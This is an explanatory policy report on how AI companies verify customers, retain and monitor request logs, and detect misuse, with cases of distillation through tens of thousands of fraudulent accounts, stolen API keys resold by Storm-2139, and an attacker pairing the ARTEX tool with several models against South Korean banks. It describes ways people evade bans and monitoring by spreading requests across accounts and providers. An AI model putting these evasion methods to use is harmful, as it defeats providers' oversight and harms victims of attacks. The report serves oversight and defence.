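Anthropic, OpenAI and Google log most requests by default but check identity selectively. Most people can use an ordinary chatbot without showing an identity document. A company is more likely to ask for one when an account looks suspicious or a customer wants access to restricted capabilities. For the riskiest capabilities, it also asks how the customer intends to use them.

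### Who has to show identification

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025, giving programmers access to advanced models if they provided a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). At first, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The limit is now one organisation per person, with no stated renewal, so one passport can no longer verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI may also ask a business for a tax number and official documents, and screen it for risk.

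OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks ordinary ChatGPT users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and makes no exceptions. Wallstreetcn reports that since January 2026 OpenAI has used account behaviour to estimate whether a user is a minor, and that adults wrongly classed as minors can lift the resulting restrictions by completing verification.

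Anthropic may ask for ID when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 extended these ID checks to appeals. SC Media reports that a user whose account Anthropic has flagged can try to keep it by submitting a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template.

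Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers programmers who use its Gemini models, describes automated scanning and manual review of suspicious projects but lists no identity check. Google checks customers more closely when they want its cybersecurity models.

### Trusted access for security work

The companies have developed trusted access furthest in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, revised in October 2026, has three tiers. OpenAI runs a two-tier programme called Daybreak, and Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program admits only organisations.

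| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What the company looks at | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional security testing | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
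| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and a separate approval | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |
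| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations | Security history and record of ethical operations | Cybersecurity versions of Gemini |

The checks get much stricter in the higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access shows ID, describes the work, and can expect a decision in about two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent report or client reference. In the vetting model from the previous section, a misuser who needs ten identities at that level must build ten believable companies. But rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, so a failed attempt is only a small setback.

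The companies also try to stop approved customers from passing access to others. OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell approved credentials and holds them responsible for everything done with those credentials. If a breach of the terms harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on liability. Google's partners must track which employees use the models. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients, and does not yet accept products that let a firm's own customers, whom Anthropic has not checked, prompt the model.

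Someone may still steal an approved account, so OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with extra protection, including a physical security key. Anthropic is phasing out API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use.

Google reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Fairwind has more than 650 partners. Trusted access in biology is less advanced. Anthropic says in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Fable models redirect professional biology requests to a weaker model or block them, and that it is building an access programme with the US government.

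### Why it helps to know who is asking

If a professional tester and a criminal both ask for code that exploits a known flaw in a bank's software, a filter that checks only the text must allow both requests or block both (Wybitul, 2025). Wybitul's paper, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that providers sort risky answers into categories and open each category only to suitably verified users. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not report a trial on real customers.

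The argument depends on how many of the people making a request are malicious. Let *r* be that share, *b* the benefit of answering an honest person, and *h* the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *r*)*b* > *rh*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that answering a malicious person does 500 times as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good. If one in 100 unverified people asking for the code is malicious, the expected harm is about five times the expected benefit, and the provider should refuse. If checks reduce the share to one in 2,000, the expected harm falls to about a quarter of the expected benefit, and the provider should answer.

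Identity checks can also help a provider stop more misuse by unverified users. Once honest testers can get verified access, refusing an unverified request is less likely to block legitimate work, so the provider can filter ordinary accounts more strictly.

Verification supplements other safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) combines access restrictions with monitoring, security and training that makes models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra even for verified members of Daybreak Blue, and acknowledges in the application form that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

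Checking a passport also can't establish whether the bank agreed to the test. Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Applicants confirm this themselves, so a dishonest one could lie.

### What a request log adds to a sales log

An AI company's request log contains the customer's question, the answer and often a long series of follow-ups, so a reviewer can frequently tell what the customer was trying to do. A pharmacy's record of a cold medicine sale doesn't show whether the buyer wanted to treat a cold or make methamphetamine.

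Some misuse becomes visible only when a company examines many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping the model will eventually comply. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve several accounts, so the company needs to store data long enough to compare them.

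This could make smurfing riskier with AI than with medicine. Ten smurfs look like ten ordinary customers in a sales database. But if ten AI accounts all work on the same unusual program or mention the same target, an analyst can link them by content even if every ID is genuine, so each additional account raises the risk for the others.

The content of AI chats can help identify a user without an ID check, as a recent hacking case suggests. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes how the security firm CrowdStrike investigated attacks on South Korean banks. The attacker had left folders open on the internet that contained AI chat histories, including a request for a CV that listed the results of the attacks. CrowdStrike concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. But the investigators found the chats in the attacker's own files,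 so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI company would have noticed the attacks in its logs.

Request logs are harder to interpret than sales logs. A sales database can add up exactly how many grams someone bought, whereas software or a reviewer has to judge whether a conversation is harmful, and users can lie about their purpose. A business that builds an app on a model may also send thousands of people's requests through one account. The log then identifies the business, which may not know who its users are.

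AI companies scan requests automatically, which police could not do with paper logbooks. Anthropic's staff cannot read business customers' retained conversations by default. If the automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

### How long the companies keep requests

US pharmacies must keep a buyer's details for at least two years. AI companies usually keep business customers' requests for one or two months, but keep suspicious ones longer. Anthropic can keep flagged consumer chats for two years and the scores its safety software gave them for seven years, according to *How long do you store my data?*. The same limits apply to Anthropic's business customers.

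The rules vary by product. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the rules for business customers using its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI and Google give their rules for business customers in their documentation.

| Service | Usual retention | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | None for flagged chats |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, for businesses | At least 30 days | Eligible customers can use Fable without retention for a limited time |
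| OpenAI's models, for programmers | Up to 30 days | Customers whom OpenAI approves for zero data retention or a similar option |
| Gemini API | 55 days | None listed |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, but only for suspicious activity | Customers with a Master Agreement, a separately negotiated contract |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review |
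| Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves |

A company that keeps request logs for 30 days can catch a burst of suspicious requests but may miss a slow campaign. If someone misuses a model steadily for six months without triggering a flag, the company holds only about a sixth of the record at any time. Investigators who learn of an attack two months later may find that the relevant logs have been deleted.

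Many companies that handle medical, legal or financial data had agreements that their AI provider would store nothing. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's promise in August to keep the option. Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary exemption, citing their difficulties with regulation, though competition may also have played a part.

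Both companies are now developing ways to monitor requests that the customer stores. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI a signal giving the type and severity of the problem. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, OpenAI's staff can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer but cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

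These systems should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the business wants to catch the thief. They offer less protection if the business itself is misusing the AI, since it holds the evidence and decides how to investigate its own warnings. Separate storage could also recreate the problem of paper logbooks in different pharmacies if the AI company cannot compare requests across customers.

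Anthropic's real-time filters still check requests from customers who are exempt from data retention. OpenAI can withdraw an exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, and its staff may then read whatever the automated systems flag. Members of Anthropic's cyber programme must accept retention unless their organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Daybreak members must apply separately for zero retention.

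### False alarms in large and small groups

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are very rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are malicious, and its detector flags 90% of malicious users and 0.1% of honest ones. It will flag 90 malicious users and about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

Now suppose 10,000 people have trusted access and five of them are malicious. The same detector flags about five malicious users (4.5 on average) and ten honest ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are correct. If *s* is the share of malicious users the detector catches and *f* the share of honest users it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

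*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| | All users | Verified group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Malicious users | 100 | 5 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | About 5 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.09% | 31% |
| Time to review them at 10 minutes each | About 16,700 hours | About 2.4 hours |

One person could review the verified group's alarms in a morning. Reviewing the others would take one full-time employee about eight years.

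A higher proportion of the detector's alarms are correct in the verified group because malicious users make up 500 times as large a share of that group. The ID check doesn't make the software more accurate, and better vetting would lower the proportion of correct alarms. If only one malicious person got through instead of five, the detector would still flag about ten honest users, and only about 8% of its alarms would be correct, but the provider would be safer.

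The other 95 malicious users remain in the general population, where they are as hard to find as before. Trusted access protects against them only if the model reliably refuses to give unverified users the restricted help.

Retained logs can reduce the false alarms. Suppose the provider checks the history of each flagged account, and this second check recognises 90% of the malicious users and clears 99% of the honest ones. That leaves 81 malicious users and about 1,000 honest ones, so one alarm in 13 is correct instead of one in 1,100. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might flag a security student's conversations.

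False alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags a random 0.1% of honest users each month, it will flag about 1.2% of them at least once in a year, or 1.2 million people out of 100 million. Banning everyone it flags would shut out many innocent people. Asking them for ID would be less harmful, but the company would collect more than a million identity documents to find at most 100 misusers, and a malicious user with a genuine passport would still pass.

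### Whether warnings change behaviour

No published trial appears to have tested whether AI users behave differently when they know about a request log, for example by telling a random half of them that the company stores and reviews their requests.

The closest randomised evidence comes from experiments on people who break into computers. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to attack. Once inside, some intruders saw a banner warning that unauthorised access was illegal and that the system was monitored, while others saw no banner. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or come back less often.

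*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which intruders who saw a surveillance banner were less likely to type commands during longer first visits. The researchers described this support for deterrence as modest.

If AI users responded the same way, warnings would do more to limit misuse that takes many requests than misuse that takes only a few. Shorter sessions might interrupt a long hacking campaign, but someone who needs five answers could get them before becoming nervous.

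The effect on AI users could be larger, because verified customers have already given the company their identification, while the intruders were anonymous and had little reason to expect to be caught. It could also be smaller, because someone who reads a warning on one AI service can easily move to another. Many AI requests, like many break-ins, also come from programs, which an on-screen warning is unlikely to deter.

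An AI company could run an inexpensive trial to test whether telling users about request logs deters misuse. After the model refuses a request, the company could show a random half of users a notice that it keeps and reviews such requests, then compare how many in each half try again to get the forbidden answer. The trial could hardly measure serious misuse directly, because confirmed misusers are so rare. The company would also need to find out whether people who stopped had given up or switched to another provider.

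Logging can also deter honest people. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell suddenly after news reports about US government surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles was lawful, and most readers presumably had ordinary reasons. The study was not randomized, but it suggests that a fall in sensitive requests after a warning would not necessarily mean less misuse.

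### Privacy and the theft of identity documents

Anthropic keeps verified names separate from personal conversations to limit the privacy risk of linking them. The verification firm Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images or use them for marketing.

The separation makes casual snooping harder, but Anthropic can still look at Persona's records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic also sets the rules for how long Persona keeps the data, and it will hand over identity data in response to a valid legal demand. A court could therefore obtain both the name and whatever conversations the company still has. Short retention protects against this better than a promise about who may read the log, but it also leaves less evidence of misuse.

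Stored documents also attract thieves. Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that an attack on a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals. Anthropic's appeals process collects the same kind of document. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* shows that Persona also verifies organisations for OpenAI, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

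*How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Popular AI and Geudens, 2026) argues that mandatory checks force people to create the stores of data that thieves want. Its example is a theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Belgium. The theft illustrates the danger of central storage, but it is little evidence about verification firms because it involved a supplier to municipal recycling centres rather than an identity check.

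Anthropic says it encrypts the data, collects only what it needs and places contractual limits on its contractors. Deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the result would be safer, but it would make later appeals and investigations harder because nobody could re-examine the original document.

### Exclusion and wrongful bans

Identity checks exclude honest users who lack a suitable document. Both companies reject digital IDs and temporary paper ones. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards from supported countries, which helps some migrants. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

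The rules also favour established businesses. A freelance security tester cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, even with years of experience. The restriction helps prevent false applications, because a company with a public record is harder to invent than an individual's description of their work. But independent researchers find many security flaws, and slowing them down could leave some of them unfixed for longer.

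People who fail a check keep their standard access, which is adequate while the standard models meet most needs. It becomes less adequate as companies require verification for more professional work, as they already do for some work in cybersecurity and biology.

Verification can also go wrong for people who have the right documents. OpenAI admitted that it had removed some Daybreak Blue members' access because of a technical issue in its process. It told them to apply again but did not promise to restore their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another forum thread, a user described losing approved access in August and then seeing a message that they might be ineligible. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification.

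Appeals can correct some mistakes. Anthropic lets users contest a ban, and Google provides a link for appeals when it suspends or closes an account. Google may contact a customer or limit use before it suspends an account, and it describes permanent closure as a last resort.

A working appeals process matters more once a company has verified someone's identity, because the one-account rule that stops a misuser from returning under a new e-mail address also stops a person whom the company banned by mistake. Pharmacy customers whom NPLEx wrongly blocked could usually buy cold medicine again after 30 days, but an AI company's ban may have no end date.

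## Fraudulent accounts and the use of models without identity checks

The biggest account networks that AI companies have disclosed were used for distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from distilling its Claude models to build rivals, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. It says Chinese laboratories distilled Claude anyway, through tens of thousands of accounts.

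### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Four months later, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

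| Disclosure | Accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 1,150 |

A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts Alibaba's total at 151 million, which may include the 29 million from June.

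Anthropic linked the accounts in the February case by their behavior, without relying on ID checks. Those it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. More generally, the company looks for variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Request metadata led the company to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This supports the idea in the previous section that a request log can expose a group of accounts even if every ID is genuine.

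The links came too late to prevent much of the copying. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but still counted 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic responded with new detection software and shared its evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it said fraudsters had exploited most. The exploitation of research programmes points to a risk for trusted access, since offering vetted researchers better terms also gives fraudsters a reason to pose as researchers.

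These measures did not end the copying. Alibaba's alleged campaign began within a few months, and Moonshot also seems to have resumed copying. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, states that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after exposing Moonshot in February.

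The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Avis notes that OpenAI has made the same complaint about Chinese laboratories. According to the advisory, the six companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. Pharmacies' separate paper logbooks had the same weakness. The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare their records, a remedy similar to the one pharmacies adopted.

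### How far to trust the accusations

The counts of accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in protecting its lead. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

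Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but it accuses the laboratories of using false accounts to get around its terms and its ban on sales to China. Tian's point about the technique doesn't address that accusation.

The advisory supports the general accusation, but some of its details cannot be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on it.

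### Why copying takes so many accounts

Distillation needs a very large number of answers, but volume alone does not explain the use of 24,000 accounts. A program could have sent the February average of 670 exchanges per account in a single morning. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 each.

The large number of accounts probably protected the campaigns against bans. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from resellers, who replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Spreading the work also makes each account look ordinary. If Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted two months, the average account sent about 19 requests a day, fewer than many office workers would send.

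In the first section's model, this kind of misuse has a very high *n*, the number of identities it needs. At the model's invented cost of $80 per identity, 25,000 accounts would cost $2 million if each required a different verified person. Someone who wants five forbidden answers would need only one account, at a cost of $80. Identity checks on every account would therefore cost distillers far more than small-scale misusers.

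A company the size of Alibaba could easily afford $2 million. Recruiting 25,000 people would be harder than paying them, because any of them might reveal the scheme. The company could recruit fewer people by using each account more heavily, as Moonshot apparently did, but busier accounts are easier to notice. Resellers weaken the checks by using the same accounts for many customers, each of whom pays only a share of the cost.

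### Stolen and resold access

A misuser can avoid an identity check by using someone else's account. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that outsiders were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with OpenAI models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The outsiders had collected the keys from public websites.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, divided its work. Some members built tools for misusing the service, others sold access at different prices, and the buyers made material such as sexual images of celebrities. Verifying Microsoft's customers more carefully would not have stopped this, because the keys were stolen from genuine customers and were attached to the victims' names.

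In December 2024 Microsoft therefore sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court to find out who was responsible, and it obtained an order to seize a website that the group relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another, and several suspected members e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

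Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent. The members' reaction suggests that they feared being identified, which fits Nagin's finding about the certainty of getting caught, but it is not evidence that the misuse stopped. The four people Microsoft named had built or sold the tools. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers that one service selling such access had more than 3,500 users, who could look for another seller.

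Buying from a reseller also has drawbacks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some resellers record their customers' requests and sell the logs, so a buyer who avoids the AI company's log may end up in a less trustworthy one. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, gave medical exam questions to a resold model labelled "Gemini-2.5". It answered 37% correctly, compared with about 84% for the model Google sells under that name.

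### Prices with and without checks

The resale price of cold medicine showed how much the purchase caps cost illegal buyers. A similar test for AI would compare the price of a verified account before and after a company introduced identity checks. A sharp rise would mean the checks had made accounts scarce, and an unchanged price would mean sellers could still get them easily. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

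Other suppliers publish their prices. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. The table shows what a hypothetical job with 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would cost at list prices from August 2026, collected by the security firm PromptArmor (2026).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
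| Anthropic's Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $2,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1,100 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | About $20 |

If DeepSeek's cheap model can do the job, a misuser has a good reason to choose it even if American companies don't check identities. Identity checks add an obstacle to using American models, which already cost more. The price gap also makes displacement hard to measure, because a criminal who uses DeepSeek may never have considered Claude. Where only the strongest models can do the job, the price gap matters less and identity checks have more effect.

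### The raids on South Korean banks

One attacker combined several suppliers in the attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026. At least nine banks had reportedly been targeted by 9 October, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers and Yegaram Savings Bank on about 40,000. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation later said about 67,000 people were affected. Regulators have confirmed a wider set of incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of about 100,000 people, but the same attacker may not have caused all of them.

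CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign, and Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of its findings. The attacker broke in mainly with ARTEX, a free Chinese program that tests computer systems for weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and the attacker's copy relied mostly on DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in some sessions with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 models.

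Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that a Claude Code session does not always involve a Claude model, so headlines that blamed Claude need to be read with some care. According to news reports, the requests made to Claude itself included finding places to sell the data and writing a CV.

The attacker appears to have had little skill. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, interviewed for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), answered "All of it" when asked what AI had contributed. Meyers also blamed the banks' poor security. Several of the break-ins went through side systems for employees or loan brokers, which the banks may have tested less thoroughly than their core systems.

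CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address and from there to the open folders mentioned in the previous section. The CV request in those folders gave an age of 26, a Telegram account and a home in the southern Chinese city of Maoming. CrowdStrike thought these details likely belonged to the attacker, and it had "moderate confidence" in the broader conclusion that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The attacker had earlier given a birth date in 2007, which does not fit the age on the CV, and a man who answered the published phone number said he knew nothing about the matter.

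An identity check at Anthropic would probably not have prevented the break-ins. Without access to Claude, the attacker could still have used ARTEX, which was a free download, and DeepSeek, which the attacker seems to have reached through a reseller. Anthropic already refuses to sell to customers in China, so an attacker in Maoming who used a Claude model had got past one restriction.

An identity check could have helped identify the attacker afterwards. Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better than the folders the attacker left open, because the attacker was not hiding. But nobody has confirmed the name found in those folders. A passport record tied to the request about selling bank data would have been much stronger evidence, provided the passport was genuine and the account did not belong to a reseller. The next attacker also may not leave folders open.

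### The spread of ARTEX

The bank raider was one of many attackers using ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other hackers had used it since at least August 2026, a month after its release, against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators examined. DeepSeek's Flash models led because they were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against hacking.

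Two of those reasons, capability and price, would apply even if no company checked identity. The third suggests some displacement, since stricter safeguards at American companies would push attackers towards a model without them.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October, after reports of the bank raids, but others had already copied it. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to lawful security testers, and the count would not include panels behind firewalls.

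### Returning and switching in threat reports

AI companies regularly publish cases of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. According to ThePrint, these included distillation by seven Chinese laboratories. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI reported banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking users were developing malware. These selected cases cannot establish how often banned people return, because that would require tracking everyone the companies banned.

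Attackers' use of several suppliers at once is better documented. Besides the bank raider, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group, which the company calls VAPOR PANDA, that used DeepSeek and another commercial model in the same campaign. The security firm Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who paired DeepSeek with Claude Code against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Cisco Talos, another security firm, saw one attacker abandon a restricted model and switch to another. This is the clearest example of displacement among these cases, but it can't be used to calculate how often displacement happens.

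Some users have moved to running models on their own computers, so no AI company has a log of their requests. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had experimented with this.

Threat reports include only misuse that somebody caught, which can make bans look more effective than they are. Suppose a provider bans 100 people. Forty give up, 20 switch to an open-weight model and 40 open new accounts, of which the provider recognises ten. The provider will see that ten people came back and the other 90 seem to have gone, although 50 of those 90 are still misusing AI.

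Identity checks would make part of this measurable. If each person may verify only one account, providers can easily count banned customers who try again with the same passport. Providers could also compare lists of banned customers to see who moves between them, though this would reduce privacy somewhat and could spread one company's mistakes to the others. These counts would still miss people who borrow someone else's ID or run a model privately.

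Security firms' evidence has a different bias, toward careless attackers. CrowdStrike learned so much about the bank raider because the raider left files in the open. Careful attackers leave less behind, and they may use private models the most.

### Open-weight models as another supplier

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now trail the best closed models by some months. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed close to the leading closed systems in programming and multi-step tasks when it was released. Closed models have improved further since then.

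An identity check on a closed model's riskiest abilities therefore delays misuse only until an open-weight model can do the same work. A delay of some months can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. The delay may be longer for people with little money or skill. Kimi K3 is unusually large, so most people who wanted to run it privately would have to rent chips, and the company renting them out might run its own checks.

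Distillation may shorten the delay. If the US agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot used improper access to Claude to improve a model that anyone can now download. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It is unclear how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3, since Moonshot also did its own research and trained on other data. But even a modest contribution would mean that fraudulent accounts at one company helped improve a model that people can use without an account. An AI company that can verify only some of its customers may therefore do more good by checking those who send very large numbers of requests than by checking ordinary chatbot users.

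## Customer checks for biological AI tools and gene synthesis

Checking only the heaviest users would not stop someone who wants a single dangerous design from a biological AI tool. These tools learn from biological data to predict how proteins, genes or viruses behave, or to design new ones. A tool that predicts how readily a new virus spreads could help a vaccine team, but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. People have proposed more know-your-customer rules for biology than for other uses of AI, largely because the output is so hard to judge.

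### Why the checks focus on the user

Many of these tools produce a sequence, a string of letters that stands for the building blocks of DNA or a protein. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether the result would be toxic or cause disease. Software can look for similarities to known pathogens, but a new design may not resemble any of them, and biologists still don't know what many sequences do. The provider of such a tool therefore knows less about what it produces than a pharmacist knows about the cold medicine they sell.

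As with requests for hacking code, the right response depends on who is asking. An influenza vaccine researcher has a more obvious reason to want something that looks like an influenza protein than a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria.

The argument is strongest for new designs. Screening can still recognise close copies of known pathogens, which may be what a person with little training would try to obtain. Prediction may also improve, though Mehta and Hopkins warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that AI is making it easier to generate sequences that list-based screening misses.

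### Vouching, screening and monitoring

Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of control. The first is institutional gatekeeping. A researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or other laboratory, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the intended use. The organisation that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust, and expects more of them for riskier tools. It also refuses anyone who appears on US sanctions lists or has a conviction under biological weapons laws.

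The second tier is output screening. Software compares each new design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the user's stated purpose doesn't explain, the host can freeze the output until a person reviews it.

Behavioural monitoring, the third tier, checks for patterns that no single output would reveal, such as repeated alarms or a gradual drift from the declared project. The signals add up, and if their total crosses a threshold it triggers a review, but software alone cannot suspend anyone.

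If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool, the host can cut off everyone who works there. This gives the institution a good reason to vet applicants carefully. It also gives it a reason to keep quiet about misuse it discovers, and the proposal has no remedy for that.

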